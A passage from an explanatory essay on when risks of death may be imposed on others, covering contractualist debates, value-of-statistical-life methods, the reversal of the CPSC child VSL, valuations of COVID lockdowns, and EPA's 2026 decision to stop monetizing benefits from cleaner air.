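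In the final case, you walk down a corridor with N buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person one of the N tickets in a lottery whose winner will die. Each press is like the first snap, so it is permissible. But pressing every button cures N headaches and makes one death certain, which is like the forbidden snap. It seems that you may press each button but may not press them all. Driving has the same structure, since each trip looks harmless but a year of everyone's trips kills thousands.

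Wu replies that the problem doesn't come from risk. Suppose that under limited aggregation you should save 20 arms rather than one life, 20 fingers rather than one arm, and one life rather than any number of fingers. On Monday you can save two lives or 40 arms, so you save the arms. On Tuesday you save 1,600 fingers rather than 80 arms, and on Wednesday one life rather than 3,200 fingers. By the end you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as many of each.

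Wu thinks a believer in limited aggregation can answer this problem by deciding how to treat choices over time. The believer can judge each choice only by the people it affects and accept the worse total, or she can plan the whole series and save the two lives on Monday. Horton objects that the first approach forces her to reach a result she would be forbidden to choose all at once, and that the second makes what she should do on Monday depend on whether her weak heart will last until Tuesday.

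Wu answers that other parts of ordinary morality have the same difficulty. You might be obliged to suffer one more second of pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but not to repeat that sacrifice until it adds up to decades of pain. This is a fair defence against the charge that limited aggregation is uniquely incoherent, but it helps less with speed limits. A legislature sets one rule for all trips at once, so it can hardly claim to judge each trip separately. If it applies limited aggregation ex post, it will probably have to lower the limit. If it judges by each person's prospects, it can keep the limit but must explain why a near-certain death matters less because nobody yet knows whose it will be.

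Horton has also raised a dilemma about what happens when groups of claims are combined, which Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, disputes.

### Choosing for oneself and for others

The remaining reply is that each person may sensibly prefer a one-in-a-million risk of death to a headache, but that this doesn't make the result better for five million people taken together. A person who takes a pill for her own headache weighs her own relief against her own risk. But after all five million have taken the risk, a few have died and the benefits have gone to others, none of whom gained anything comparable to what the dead lost.

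Kowalczyk uses a shipwreck to show a drawback of this reply. One passenger is on a desert island and will die without water. The others are on a milder island and will only get migraines. A rescuer can reach just one island, and in the fog nobody knows who is where. If the rescuer goes to the desert island, everybody has a migraine but nobody dies. If the rescuer goes to the milder island, one passenger dies and the rest are fine. With a million passengers, each would face a one-in-a-million risk of death in exchange for almost certainly avoiding a migraine. If they would all take that risk, going to the desert island overrides every passenger's wishes, but following their wishes leaves someone to die of thirst to prevent migraines.

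Walen (2020), in *Risks and Weak Aggregation*, suggests that the answer for governments depends on what the policy does. A policy-maker who is essentially just affirming that individual choices are permissible needs no new view of risk for society as a whole, but one who regulates to deal with problems that emerge from many people's choices must assess the regulation as her own act. Repealing a helmet law is fairly close to affirming individual choices, while setting a speed limit is closer to regulating their combined effects, because the danger to each road user depends on how fast everyone else drives.

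The passengers in the shipwreck also all have the same chance of dying and the same chance of relief, so the rescuer can appeal to what every one of them would want. On real roads, a legislature can't justify higher speed limits this way to people who face some of the danger from fast traffic but never travel in it.

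## When may a risk of death be imposed on other people?

Suppose a new road will kill one of the million people who live near it and is worth $20 million to them in total. If nobody can tell who will die, each resident faces a one-in-a-million risk of death (one micromort) and might accept it for $10. The death then counts as a cost of $10 million, and the road passes a cost-benefit test. Before work starts, an engineer learns that the victim will be a resident named Alice. No sum would persuade her to accept certain death, so the cost is now infinite and the road fails the test, although it would still kill one person.

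Broome objected in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978) that the death has a finite price only because nobody knows who will die, which seems a poor reason to go ahead. Alice's two answers are consistent, but the government still has to decide which one to use.

### What each person could accept beforehand

One defence of using the $10 comes from contractualism, the view that a principle is right only if we can justify it to each person it affects. In the best-known version, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. A million people's complaints about headaches therefore can't be added together to make a larger complaint, so contractualists reject Norcross's claim that enough headaches could outweigh a death.

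Ex ante contractualists, among them Aaron James and Johann Frick, measure each person's complaint by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes James's example of ambulances, which may break ordinary traffic rules. This slightly raises everyone's risk of a collision, but everyone also has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day, so the exemption is in each person's interest.

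Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) puts numbers on Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of two vaccines. Vaccine A saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. Vaccine B gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because the vaccine fails. If the government chooses B, about 1,000 children will die.

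Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. For each child, vaccine A is worth 8 and vaccine B is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose B. The government can therefore tell each family that it did the best it could for their child with what it knew. The same reasoning would support the road if each resident gets a $20 benefit from it and minds the risk as much as losing $10.

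Frick would not allow a vaccine that saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others whose names the doctors already have. Those 1,000 face certain death, and nobody could justify that to them by saying that it spares other children an injury to their legs. Rüger then asks what happens if the doctors lose the list through a computer fault. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being saved unharmed, so Frick's reasoning now permits the vaccine. It thus becomes acceptable to let the same 1,000 children die because the list was lost, which is very close to Broome's original complaint.

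### The person who will certainly lose

Ex post contractualists judge a policy by how people will actually end up. If the government chooses vaccine B, some children will almost certainly die, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who walks on crutches. On this view, the government must therefore choose vaccine A, which will paralyse one leg of every child.

That is hard to accept, but the ex post view does better in other cases. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes one from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. One of 100 labourers will step on a landmine unless you remove it, but going out in the bad weather to do so will give you pneumonia. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as your illness. On the ex ante view, each labourer has only a 1% chance of the injury, so each one's complaint is a tenth as strong as yours and you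 may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is wrong, because you know that somebody will be maimed and it makes no moral difference who it is.

The ex ante view also favours people in known danger. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or cut the risk of death for 100 others from 3% to 1%, which would prevent two deaths on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because none of the others has as much at stake beforehand. With 1,000 other miners, the same cut in risk would prevent 20 deaths on average. Frick concedes that his theory favours the trapped miner too strongly in this case and must be supplemented with principles from outside contractualism.

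The ex post view forbids nearly everything. A person who knew that a new bridge would kill her would object to it, and almost any useful activity will have a victim like her. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which refuse to add up benefits across people work only for a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary conduct that carries some risk to others. She thinks the ex ante view has the opposite problem. When risks and benefits fall evenly and people don't know how they will fare, each person will choose roughly the principle that maximises total well-being, so the contractualist reaches much the same result as cost-benefit analysis.

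Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, points out that an ex post verdict can also depend on who makes the decision. Suppose polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical can prevent this but gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. If the state uses the chemical for all 40 million residents, the chance of at least one death is 63%. If Santa Barbara County uses it for its roughly 450,000 residents, the chance is about 1%. An ex post contractualist might have to forbid the state from using the chemical while allowing every county to use it, although each resident faces the same risk either way.

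### Two attempts at a middle position

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but lets people complain about the risks they faced as well as the harms they suffered. A child who gets vaccine A can object both to the paralysed leg and to having faced certain paralysis. A child who dies after vaccine B can object to the death and to a risk of only 1 in 1,000. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, B is the better choice after all. But the theory doesn't specify that weight, and Suikkanen says that different versions could match whatever the right answers turn out to be. The theory also seems to count the paralysis twice, once as a harm and once as a risk.

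Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but asks whether anyone, identified or not, is already certain to die. Suppose a government can avert a disaster either by a measure that will cause one man to lose his leg or by releasing a dust that will kill one of 40 million Californians. If the dust kills whoever has a particular gene, the person with that gene can object to certain death, even though nobody knows who she is. If a truly random process will pick the victim, each Californian can object only to a tiny risk, and the government may release the dust.

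This is the best answer to Broome, because the victim's identity no longer matters. Steuwer accepts the awkward result that whether we may use a vaccine can depend on whether its rare fatal reaction comes from a random mutation or an inherited trait. Regulators often won't know which. The distinction might still make some pollution harder to justify than traffic, since a pollutant that kills people with weak hearts is more like the case of the inherited trait than that of the random mutation.

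Frick and Steuwer also need to explain why a government may not choose a few people by lot for dangerous medical experiments, even though doing so could improve everyone's prospects before the draw. They answer that the government must be able to justify each step to each person when it takes that step, and nobody could justify the experiment to a person chosen for it. Building a fast road involves no such step, because no official ever sends a particular driver to her death.

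### Paying the victims

Victims of a risky activity would have less to complain about if the people who gain from it compensated them. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the people who gain should do this. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths without ever flying, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. On average, ten will be hurt. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, or 50 cents to every resident in advance. Either scheme would cost about $5 million.

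Before any accident, the schemes are worth the same to each resident, and an advance payment of $1 would be better than either. Yet it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that he is owed nothing more because he was paid a dollar. Most people would prefer the insurance, but Endörfer replies that a large enough advance payment would change their minds, even though the farmer would still get nothing after the accident.

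An ex ante contractualist could answer by separating, as Fried does, the question of whether an activity is permissible from the question of what we owe its victims. We might allow flights because of everyone's prospects and still owe the farmer a new start because of what happened to him. Endörfer objects that if what we owe him is enough to make up for the injury, the ex post view would permit the flights too, and could no longer be said to forbid everything.

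That solution works for injuries but not for deaths, since no payment can make up for the loss to someone who has died. Endörfer would still allow ambulances to speed if doing so saves more lives than it takes. Otherwise, he accepts that perhaps we shouldn't route aircraft over homes or set speed limits that are almost certain to kill someone.

### Roads and the exchange of risks

According to Waisman's *At Risk with No Benefit* (2025), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. If they couldn't, nobody could heat a house or drive a car. Driving is acceptable because it is reciprocal. Drivers may expose one another to danger, and all of them can get around more easily.

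Hansson extends this to less direct exchanges. You might live beside a factory that makes something only I use, while I live beside one that makes something only you use. He requires that the arrangement as a whole benefit each person, that the practice keep working towards fairness, and that people have as much influence over the risks they face as possible without losing the benefits.

A pedestrian who drives on other days is part of the exchange, but one who never drives is not, because walking puts almost nobody else in danger. Hansson can still argue that the non-driver benefits from buses, deliveries and ambulances, and accepts the practice by using them. This argument is less convincing for a six-year-old, who has no say in how she travels. Most children will drive eventually, so the exchange may be fair over a whole life, but a child who dies on the road never gets the chance to drive.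 Adults who can't drive because of poverty, disability or age may never get that chance either.

People without cars are probably still better off with roads than without them. That justifies having traffic, but it doesn't justify any particular speed. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 80,000 drive. Raising the speed limit from 20 to 30 mph saves each driver 15 hours a year, worth $150 to her, and adds ten micromorts a year to everyone's risk, or one expected death a year across the town. At $10 a micromort, each driver gains a net $50 and each of the 20,000 others loses $100. The total gain is $2 million a year, so the higher limit passes a cost-benefit test. An ex ante contractualist would reject it, because each resident without a car loses $100 at the higher limit, which is more than the $50 each driver would forgo at the lower one. If everybody drove, everybody would gain $50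 and nobody would have a complaint.

### Pollution and people who gain nothing

Waisman, a law professor, uses the same distinction to argue that cost-benefit analysis based on the VSL has no moral basis when applied to pollution. His main example is people who catch their own food downstream from power plants that release lead. A fisher may buy nothing from those plants but still benefit from electricity in general. If she would pay $5,000 a year for electricity and $1,000 to remove the 1 in 10,000 risk of death from generating it, she is better off with the electricity and the risk than with neither. The plants may therefore operate, but this doesn't settle how much they should spend on safety.

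Suppose 100,000 fishers each face a 1 in 50,000 risk of death, and a rule would halve it. The rule would prevent one death and cost $12 million, split among 100,000 electricity customers who would pay $120 each. With a VSL of $10 million, the rule fails a cost-benefit test. Each fisher then keeps an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death so that other people can save $120 each.

Waisman's weakest objection, which he traces to Broome, is that the VSL measures only the harm of exposure to a risk and leaves out the death itself. People pay to avoid a risk of death mainly because they might die, and in the standard model the VSL already includes the loss from dying. Adding the death separately would count it twice, unless exposure is a serious harm in its own right.

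His objection about who pays is much stronger. A person who turns down a $120 safety device keeps the $120, but the fishers keep nothing if the rule is rejected. If the same $12 million were spread over a million customers, each would pay $12. The rule would still fail a cost-benefit test, but an ex ante contractualist would require it because each customer would lose only $12 and each fisher would gain protection worth $100 to her. Real costs per household can be even smaller. When EPA tightened its limits on power-plant wastewater in 2015, it expected the average household's electricity bill to rise by $1.42 a year. Waisman found that EPA did not examine in any of its analyses how far the people at risk benefited from the plants or paid for the controls.

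Comparing one customer with one fisher makes almost any cost look small if enough customers share it. A rule that cost $1 billion and prevented one death would take $10 from each of 100 million customers. A hundred such rules would cost each customer $1,000 and prevent 100 deaths, at 100 times the usual VSL for each. A contractualist would have to judge the rules together to avoid this problem. Waisman himself prefers to reduce such risks as far as an industry can afford without endangering its survival, a standard that some US laws already use.

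A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reply that people who lose from one rule gain from others, so everyone comes out ahead in the long run. That would be Hansson's exchange of risks on a very large scale, but he doubts that anyone could keep track of such exchanges across different parts of the economy. The people who live nearest to the pollution may also lose repeatedly.

### Does avoiding harm come first?

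Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that safety deserves extra weight because death or disability takes away abilities that people need whatever they want from life. Few benefits add as much as these harms take away. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination, for instance, is indispensable to a tennis champion but of little use to a law professor. Keating bases this priority on autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives, and concludes that only gains of comparable importance can justify a significant risk of devastating injury. A reliable electricity supply might justify such a risk, but cheaper perfume would not.

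Welfare economists and like-minded legal scholars reply that spending more on safety than it is worth to people makes them worse off overall. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner say that no theory of well-being supports reducing risks as far as an industry can afford. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell think that most legal rules should maximise wealth and that governments should use taxes to share it fairly.

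The economists' argument is most persuasive when the people who pay for protection are also the people at risk. Making the fishers spend $120 each on protection that they value at $100 would leave them worse off. When other people would pay, the argument depends on compensating the fishers, which the cost-benefit test doesn't require and which may never happen. The government could in theory tax electricity customers to fund the compensation, but until it does, the fishers bear the risk and get nothing for it.

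Economists also rightly argue that if the same $12 million could prevent five deaths somewhere else, even someone who shares Keating's priority for avoiding harm has a strong reason to spend it there. That priority also concerns significant risks, so it is more relevant to decades of breathing factory fumes than to a single micromort.

### From private choices to public rules

Private trade-offs are the best guide to policy when the same people bear the risk, get the benefit and pay for the safety. Waisman gives the example of arsenic in drinking water. The customers drink the water, and their bills are likely to rise if the company has to filter it more thoroughly. Cleaner water is a purchase they could sensibly make for themselves, so a regulator can ask what it is worth to them. Their answer is a good guide only if they understand the risk, and most ferry passengers to Freetown did not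 understand theirs.

Vaccination is similar when everyone has about the same chance of a bad reaction. Wages can reasonably guide some workplace rules too, because workers may pay for part of their own safety by earning less. In the plants that Lee and Taylor studied, pay fell after inspections made the work less dangerous. On a motorway, most of the people at risk in crashes are also travelling faster, but van Benthem found that the exhaust reaches people who aren't.

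Drivers' own choices aren't enough to justify a speed limit on a residential street. A driver who accepts a micromort (a one-in-a-million risk of death) to save an hour gives some evidence of how she values her time and safety, but she has no right to impose that risk on a neighbour who doesn't drive. A council could justify a 30 mph limit to him if faster buses and deliveries made up for the extra danger, or if it built crossings that removed the danger. Data on wages and car purchases can help a regulator estimate how much a small risk from factory pollution matters to the people who breathe the air, but they can't justify exposing those people to it so that somebody else's electricity is cheaper.

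## How governments price a reduction in risk

Suppose a road-safety rule costs $12 million and its only benefit is preventing one statistical death. The rule fails a cost-benefit test at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, but passes at the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for analyses with a base year of 2025.

Real rules also prevent injuries, and nobody knows exactly how many deaths they will prevent. An analyst can instead calculate how many deaths a rule would have to prevent to break even. If each prevented death is valued at $14.2 million, a $12 million rule would have to prevent 0.85 deaths on average.

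The value of a risk reduction also depends on when it occurs, which matters especially for diseases such as cancer that appear long after exposure. Agencies often let the VSL grow with future incomes and then discount the result, treating a later benefit as worth less than the same benefit today. If the VSL is $10 million now and grows by 1% a year, preventing one death in 20 years' time is worth $6.8 million today at a discount rate of 3% a year, but only $3.2 million at 7%. A rule costing $5 million now to prevent that death would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 3% but not at 7%.

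### Where the official figures come from

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) compares the VSLs of three agencies in 2022 dollars. EPA used $11.0 million, the Department of Transportation $12.5 million, and the Department of Health and Human Services $12.3 million.

These figures are much closer together than the estimates in the research behind them, partly because all three draw on wage studies. The Department of Transportation uses only wage studies, and 21 of EPA's 26 studies are wage studies. The health department combines wage studies with three surveys. Any error that wage studies share will therefore affect all three figures.

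The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) starts from a figure of $9.1 million for 2012 and adjusts it for changes in prices and real incomes:

New VSL = old VSL × change in prices × change in real income

The department assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to real income. If prices rose by 3% in a year and real earnings by 1%, the department would multiply $14.2 million by 1.03 and then by 1.01 to get $14.8 million.

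The price adjustment only keeps a rule's benefits comparable with its costs, since the cost of a guard rail also rises with inflation. The income adjustment allows more rules to pass, because it is based on the assumption that people in a richer country will pay more for safety. Consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2012 and 2025 while the department's VSL rose by 56%, so income growth raised the VSL by about 11% in real terms. Neither adjustment corrects any error in the original $9.1 million.

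### One value for rich and poor

Agencies raise the VSL as the country gets richer, but in any given year they use the same VSL for rich and poor people. Willingness to pay rises with income, so a regulator who followed it strictly would value airline passengers' safety more highly than bus passengers'.

Suppose two towns of 100,000 people could each spend $8 million on a water filter that would remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for every resident. People in the richer town would pay $150 each for this, and people in the poorer town $50. If the government used a VSL of $15 million for the richer town and $5 million for the poorer one, it would approve only the richer town's filter. With a single VSL of $10 million, it would approve both.

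Whether this helps the poorer town depends on who pays. If national taxpayers pay, its residents get protection worth $50 each for almost nothing. If the cost is added to local water bills, each resident pays $80 for protection worth $50 to her, which leaves her $30 worse off than without the filter. A single VSL is therefore easier to defend as equal treatment when other people pay for the protection.

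### Older people and children

Age has been more controversial than income. In 2003 EPA analysed Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to cut pollution from power plants. One set of estimates valued preventing an older person's death at 37% less than preventing a younger adult's, a ratio taken from Jones-Lee's British survey work. If four-fifths of the deaths prevented were among older people, that reduction would cut the total value of the deaths prevented by about 30%. EPA dropped the adjustment after a public outcry over the "senior discount", and other agencies have avoided anything similar since.

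The critics had a strong political case, but the evidence on what older people would pay is mixed. Older people have fewer years left to protect, but often more savings to spend on protecting them. Ketcham and colleagues' VSL of just under $1 million at age 67 would justify a much larger discount than EPA's, if patients understood what their medical spending bought. Using a single VSL for all ages avoids insulting older people with a lower value, but it also values a few extra months for a 90-year-old the same as 60 extra years for a 20-year-old.

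In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission departed from the single value in the other direction, adopting a VSL of $13.0 million for adults and $26.0 million for children. With the higher value, a furniture rule that cost $20 million for each child's death it prevented would pass a cost-benefit test that it would fail with the adult value.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission based the doubling on five publications, in which the child value was 1.2 to 2.9 times the adult value. Children can't state their own willingness to pay, so the studies measured what parents would give up to protect them. The Commission also cited safety caps on medicines and parents' spending on baby-proofing as signs that society prioritizes children's safety.

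The Commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 with a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It had decided that the evidence was too weak. The research came from a handful of surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, and concerned deaths from illnesses such as cancer, not accidents with products. Other agencies used one value for all ages. Doubling the value for children also meant that the value of protecting a person would halve on her 18th birthday. The Commission worried that courts might strike down rules that relied on the doubling, and that it would seem to be inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted.

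The cliff is a real defect, though a value that declined gradually with age would remove it. Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote the review behind the doubling, had told the Commission that the ratio was uncertain and had suggested more gradual alternatives. But using a single VSL means setting the ratio at one, and every ratio in the five publications was higher, even if chance could explain some of the differences. The mismatch between cancer and product accidents is no worse than the mismatch in the usual practice of valuing deaths from pollution with data on dangerous jobs.

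In a 2026 press release, *Trump CPSC Reverses Biden-Era Flawed Economic Methodology*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission accused the old guidance of "double-counting the lives of children". That description is wrong, because valuing a child's safety more highly than an adult's is a judgement about what people want, not an arithmetic error like counting one death as two.

### Counting well-being instead of money

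Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) that governments should stop measuring reductions in risk in dollars. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so dollar totals distort how much a policy helps or hurts people. Adler would estimate how each policy affects each person's lifetime well-being and combine the results. A utilitarian would add them up, while a prioritarian would give extra weight to gains for people whose lives are going worse.

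Suppose a year of life on $200,000 contains twice as much well-being as a year on $20,000, and an extra dollar does ten times as much good for the poorer person. The same reduction in risk then produces twice as much well-being for the richer person, but she would pay 20 times as much for it. A government that used each person's own VSL would give her protection 20 times as much weight as the poorer person's, while one that used the usual single VSL would weight them equally. A utilitarian would give hers twice as much weight, and a prioritarian might give more weight to the poorer person's.

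Unlike a single VSL, Adler's method also adjusts costs for how rich the payer is. In the same example, a $100 charge does ten times as much harm to the poorer person as to the richer one. The $12 million road-safety rule might therefore pass only if rich drivers, rather than poor ones, paid for it.

The method gives a reason to treat people differently by age. A utilitarian would usually protect a 20-year-old before a 70-year-old because the younger person has more years left. A prioritarian would add that someone who dies at 20 has had much less life than someone who has reached 70. This would probably revive the anger of 2003, but the argument would at least be about fairness between lives rather than what retired people can afford.

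The main difficulty with Adler's approach is that officials would have to compare well-being between people and decide how much extra weight to give the worse off, and both steps involve moral judgment. Adler's defenders can reply that adding up dollars does too, since it treats a dollar as equally important whoever loses it.

### What a lockdown was worth

Adjusting the value of a statistical life (VSL) for age makes a large difference for COVID-19, which mostly killed older people. In the spring of 2020, Greenstone and Nigam estimated in *Does Social Distancing Matter?* that moderate social distancing would prevent about 1.7 million American deaths by October. They started from the US government's VSL, then about $11.5 million, and lowered it for older people. They valued preventing these deaths at about $8 trillion, or an average of $4.7 million each. Without the age adjustment, the total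 would have been almost $20 trillion.

In *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve for COVID-19*, Thunström and colleagues (2020) estimated how many deaths social distancing would prevent and how much economic output it would cost. In their main scenario, distancing prevented 1.24 million deaths and reduced output by $7.2 trillion. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million for everyone, the benefits exceeded the costs by $5.2 trillion.

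Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2021), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, compared three ways of valuing these deaths. The first uses the same VSL at every age. The second uses a VSL that peaks in middle age, as it does in many wage studies. The third gives every remaining year of life the same value, so that a person with ten years left counts for much less than one with 40. Applying their averages to Thunström and colleagues' figures gives these results:

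| How the VSL varies with age | Average value per COVID-19 death | Value of preventing 1.24 million deaths | Net benefit of distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every age | $10.63 million | $13.2 trillion | $6.0 trillion |
| Peaks in middle age | $8.31 million | $10.3 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Same value for each remaining year | $4.47 million | $5.5 trillion | −$1.7 trillion |

The epidemic and the economic losses are the same in every row. Someone would have called the policy a mistake if they valued each year of life equally, but a great success if they valued each person equally.

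These totals don't settle whether lockdowns were worthwhile, because they leave out lost schooling and loneliness, and because many people would have stayed at home without any order. A VSL is also unsuitable for the people in most danger, because it applies only to small changes in risk. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying from the virus, a VSL of $10 million implies that she would pay $500,000 to remove that risk, which is more than most people that age have.

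### EPA stops valuing cleaner air

For several decades, most of the estimated benefits of US federal regulation came from preventing early deaths caused by fine particles (PM2.5, no more than 2.5 micrometres across) and ozone, the main ingredient of smog. In 2024 EPA lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, quote the agency's forecast that in 2032 the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net benefits, with as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million, which is all the public would have seen if EPA had left out the health benefits.

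In January 2026, EPA announced that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" in an economic analysis published with a rule on new gas turbines (EPA, 2026). It said it would continue to estimate emissions and would put a money value on the health effects again once it was confident enough in its models.

The agency's main reason was that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It argued that the effects had become more uncertain as the air got cleaner. It also criticised its shortcut of multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average value, since a ton released near a city harms more people than a ton released far away. Finally, it questioned whether to count benefits in places that already meet the national air quality standards, which it described as the widely understood line between clean and unacceptable air.

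Critics accused EPA of valuing human life at zero dollars. The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, and a spokesperson said it still considers lives saved and people's health, according to ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026). The turbine analysis does describe the illnesses that pollution causes and states that fine particles are associated with premature death.

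Besides declining to put a price on deaths, EPA did not estimate how many the rule would prevent. Readers could have compared that number with the cost even without a VSL. Instead, EPA gave the expected change in emissions, a reduction of 15 to 296 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2032. Few readers can tell from this whether the rule will prevent ten deaths or none.

EPA was less cautious about costs. It estimated that the rule would save industry $33.8 million to $87.0 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate. Part of that calculation uses the price of a more expensive pollution control, because the agency had no data on the simpler one that many turbines would need. EPA published the figures even though it acknowledged that this probably made the costs too high.

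### The case against leaving the benefits out

Hubbell and Krupnick work at Resources for the Future, a research institution in Washington. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. But the National Academies and several of the EPA's own scientific panels had reviewed and supported the agency's methods.

On precision, Hubbell and Krupnick point out that EPA had been publishing ranges and confidence intervals for decades, and that the turbine analysis spends only six lines on the uncertainty of its costs. If uncertainty justified leaving out an estimate, it would justify leaving out many cost estimates too.

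An uncertain benefit also has value. Suppose a rule costs $12 million and has an even chance of preventing four deaths or none. On average it prevents two deaths, a benefit worth $20 million at a VSL of $10 million. An official who leaves that benefit out of the comparison treats the rule as if it were certain to prevent no deaths.

EPA's question about cleaner areas is its most serious scientific point, because a large share of the estimated benefits may come from places that already meet the standard. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the standard marks the level at which EPA judged the evidence strong enough to act, and that people still die from pollution below it. Almost all the experts EPA consulted found no safe threshold, although the evidence gets weaker below about 8 micrograms per cubic metre. This supports giving wider ranges for the benefits in the cleanest places, but not leaving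 those benefits out.

Many of these benefits come from rules aimed at other pollutants, so some officials have been reluctant to count them. Hubbell and Krupnick compare leaving them out to analyzing the national 55 mph speed limit, which was meant to save fuel, without counting the deaths it prevented.

Even some people who distrusted EPA's old estimates objected to the change. *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), a Regulatory Review commentary republished by George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, agrees that past practice tended to exaggerate the benefits but concludes that leaving them out altogether can't be the solution.

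### Later rules and court cases

The missing figures may have had little direct effect on the turbine rule. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that presidents require these dollar comparisons through executive orders, which courts don't enforce. The Clean Air Act tells EPA to base turbine limits on the best available technology, considering its cost, and the agency did not claim to have weighed that cost against health. The final limits were still much looser than the 2024 proposal. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* reports that EPA expected them to cut emissions by significantly less than the proposal would have.

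Noha Haggag of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, argues in *EPA's many rollbacks of pollution protections ignore the value of lives saved* (2026) that the law does restrict EPA here. She cites a 1990 provision against assuming that a benefit has zero value unless specific data support this, and court rulings against agencies that ignored benefits because they were uncertain. EPA could argue that the provision doesn't cover the analysis of a single rule, because it led the agency to write general reports on the costs and benefits of the whole Clean Air Act. The court rulings look like the stronger argument.

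In March 2026 six environmental and health groups asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the turbine rule. NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* objects to both the limits and the new position on health benefits. The oil and gas industry also challenged the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). Two weeks after the environmental groups sued, health groups brought a separate case over weaker limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants. According to Haggag, EPA did not calculate the health effects of that rule either.

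In February 2026, EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Those standards also reduced soot and smog, because cleaner cars burn less fuel. The Regulatory Review's *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) reports that the extra soot and smog are expected to cause more than 2,500 early deaths a year, and that EPA gave these deaths no money value. At the agency's own VSL of $11.0 million in 2022 dollars, 2,500 deaths would count as a cost of $27.5 billion a year.

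EPA repealed the greenhouse gas standards for power plants in September. In November, Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimated in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that EPA's repeals of greenhouse gas standards, together with a proposed weakening of other vehicle standards, would worsen air quality enough to cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. The health benefits lost from the power-plant repeal alone are worth more than twice what EPA expects it to save. That repeal therefore has a net cost once health is counted, even without climate effects, although it would pass a test that counted only the savings.

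These forecasts depend on models of electricity demand and of how people choose cars, and the true number of deaths could be quite different. But the savings would exceed the lost health benefits from the power-plant repeal only if those benefits were less than half as large as estimated.

### When a missing price weakens protection

Objections to pricing deaths used to come mainly from people who wanted stronger rules. When the Reagan administration put dollar values on workers' lives in the 1980s, some supporters of regulation argued that no dollar figure could measure the value of safety. Arnold & Porter note that the two sides have since partly switched positions. Progressives now cite the very large estimated benefits of clean air, and conservatives question the calculations.

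The change makes sense, because leaving out the VSL can make rules either stricter or weaker. When the law tells an agency to protect health whatever the cost, the agency can set a strict limit without a VSL, and adding one might weaken the limit. When officials are looking for savings, leaving out the VSL means the dollar total includes compliance costs but not deaths. EPA stopped using the VSL for fine particles and ozone without replacing it with a stricter duty, such as Waisman's standard of reducing risks as far as an industry can afford.

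## Rules that limit risk without putting a price on it

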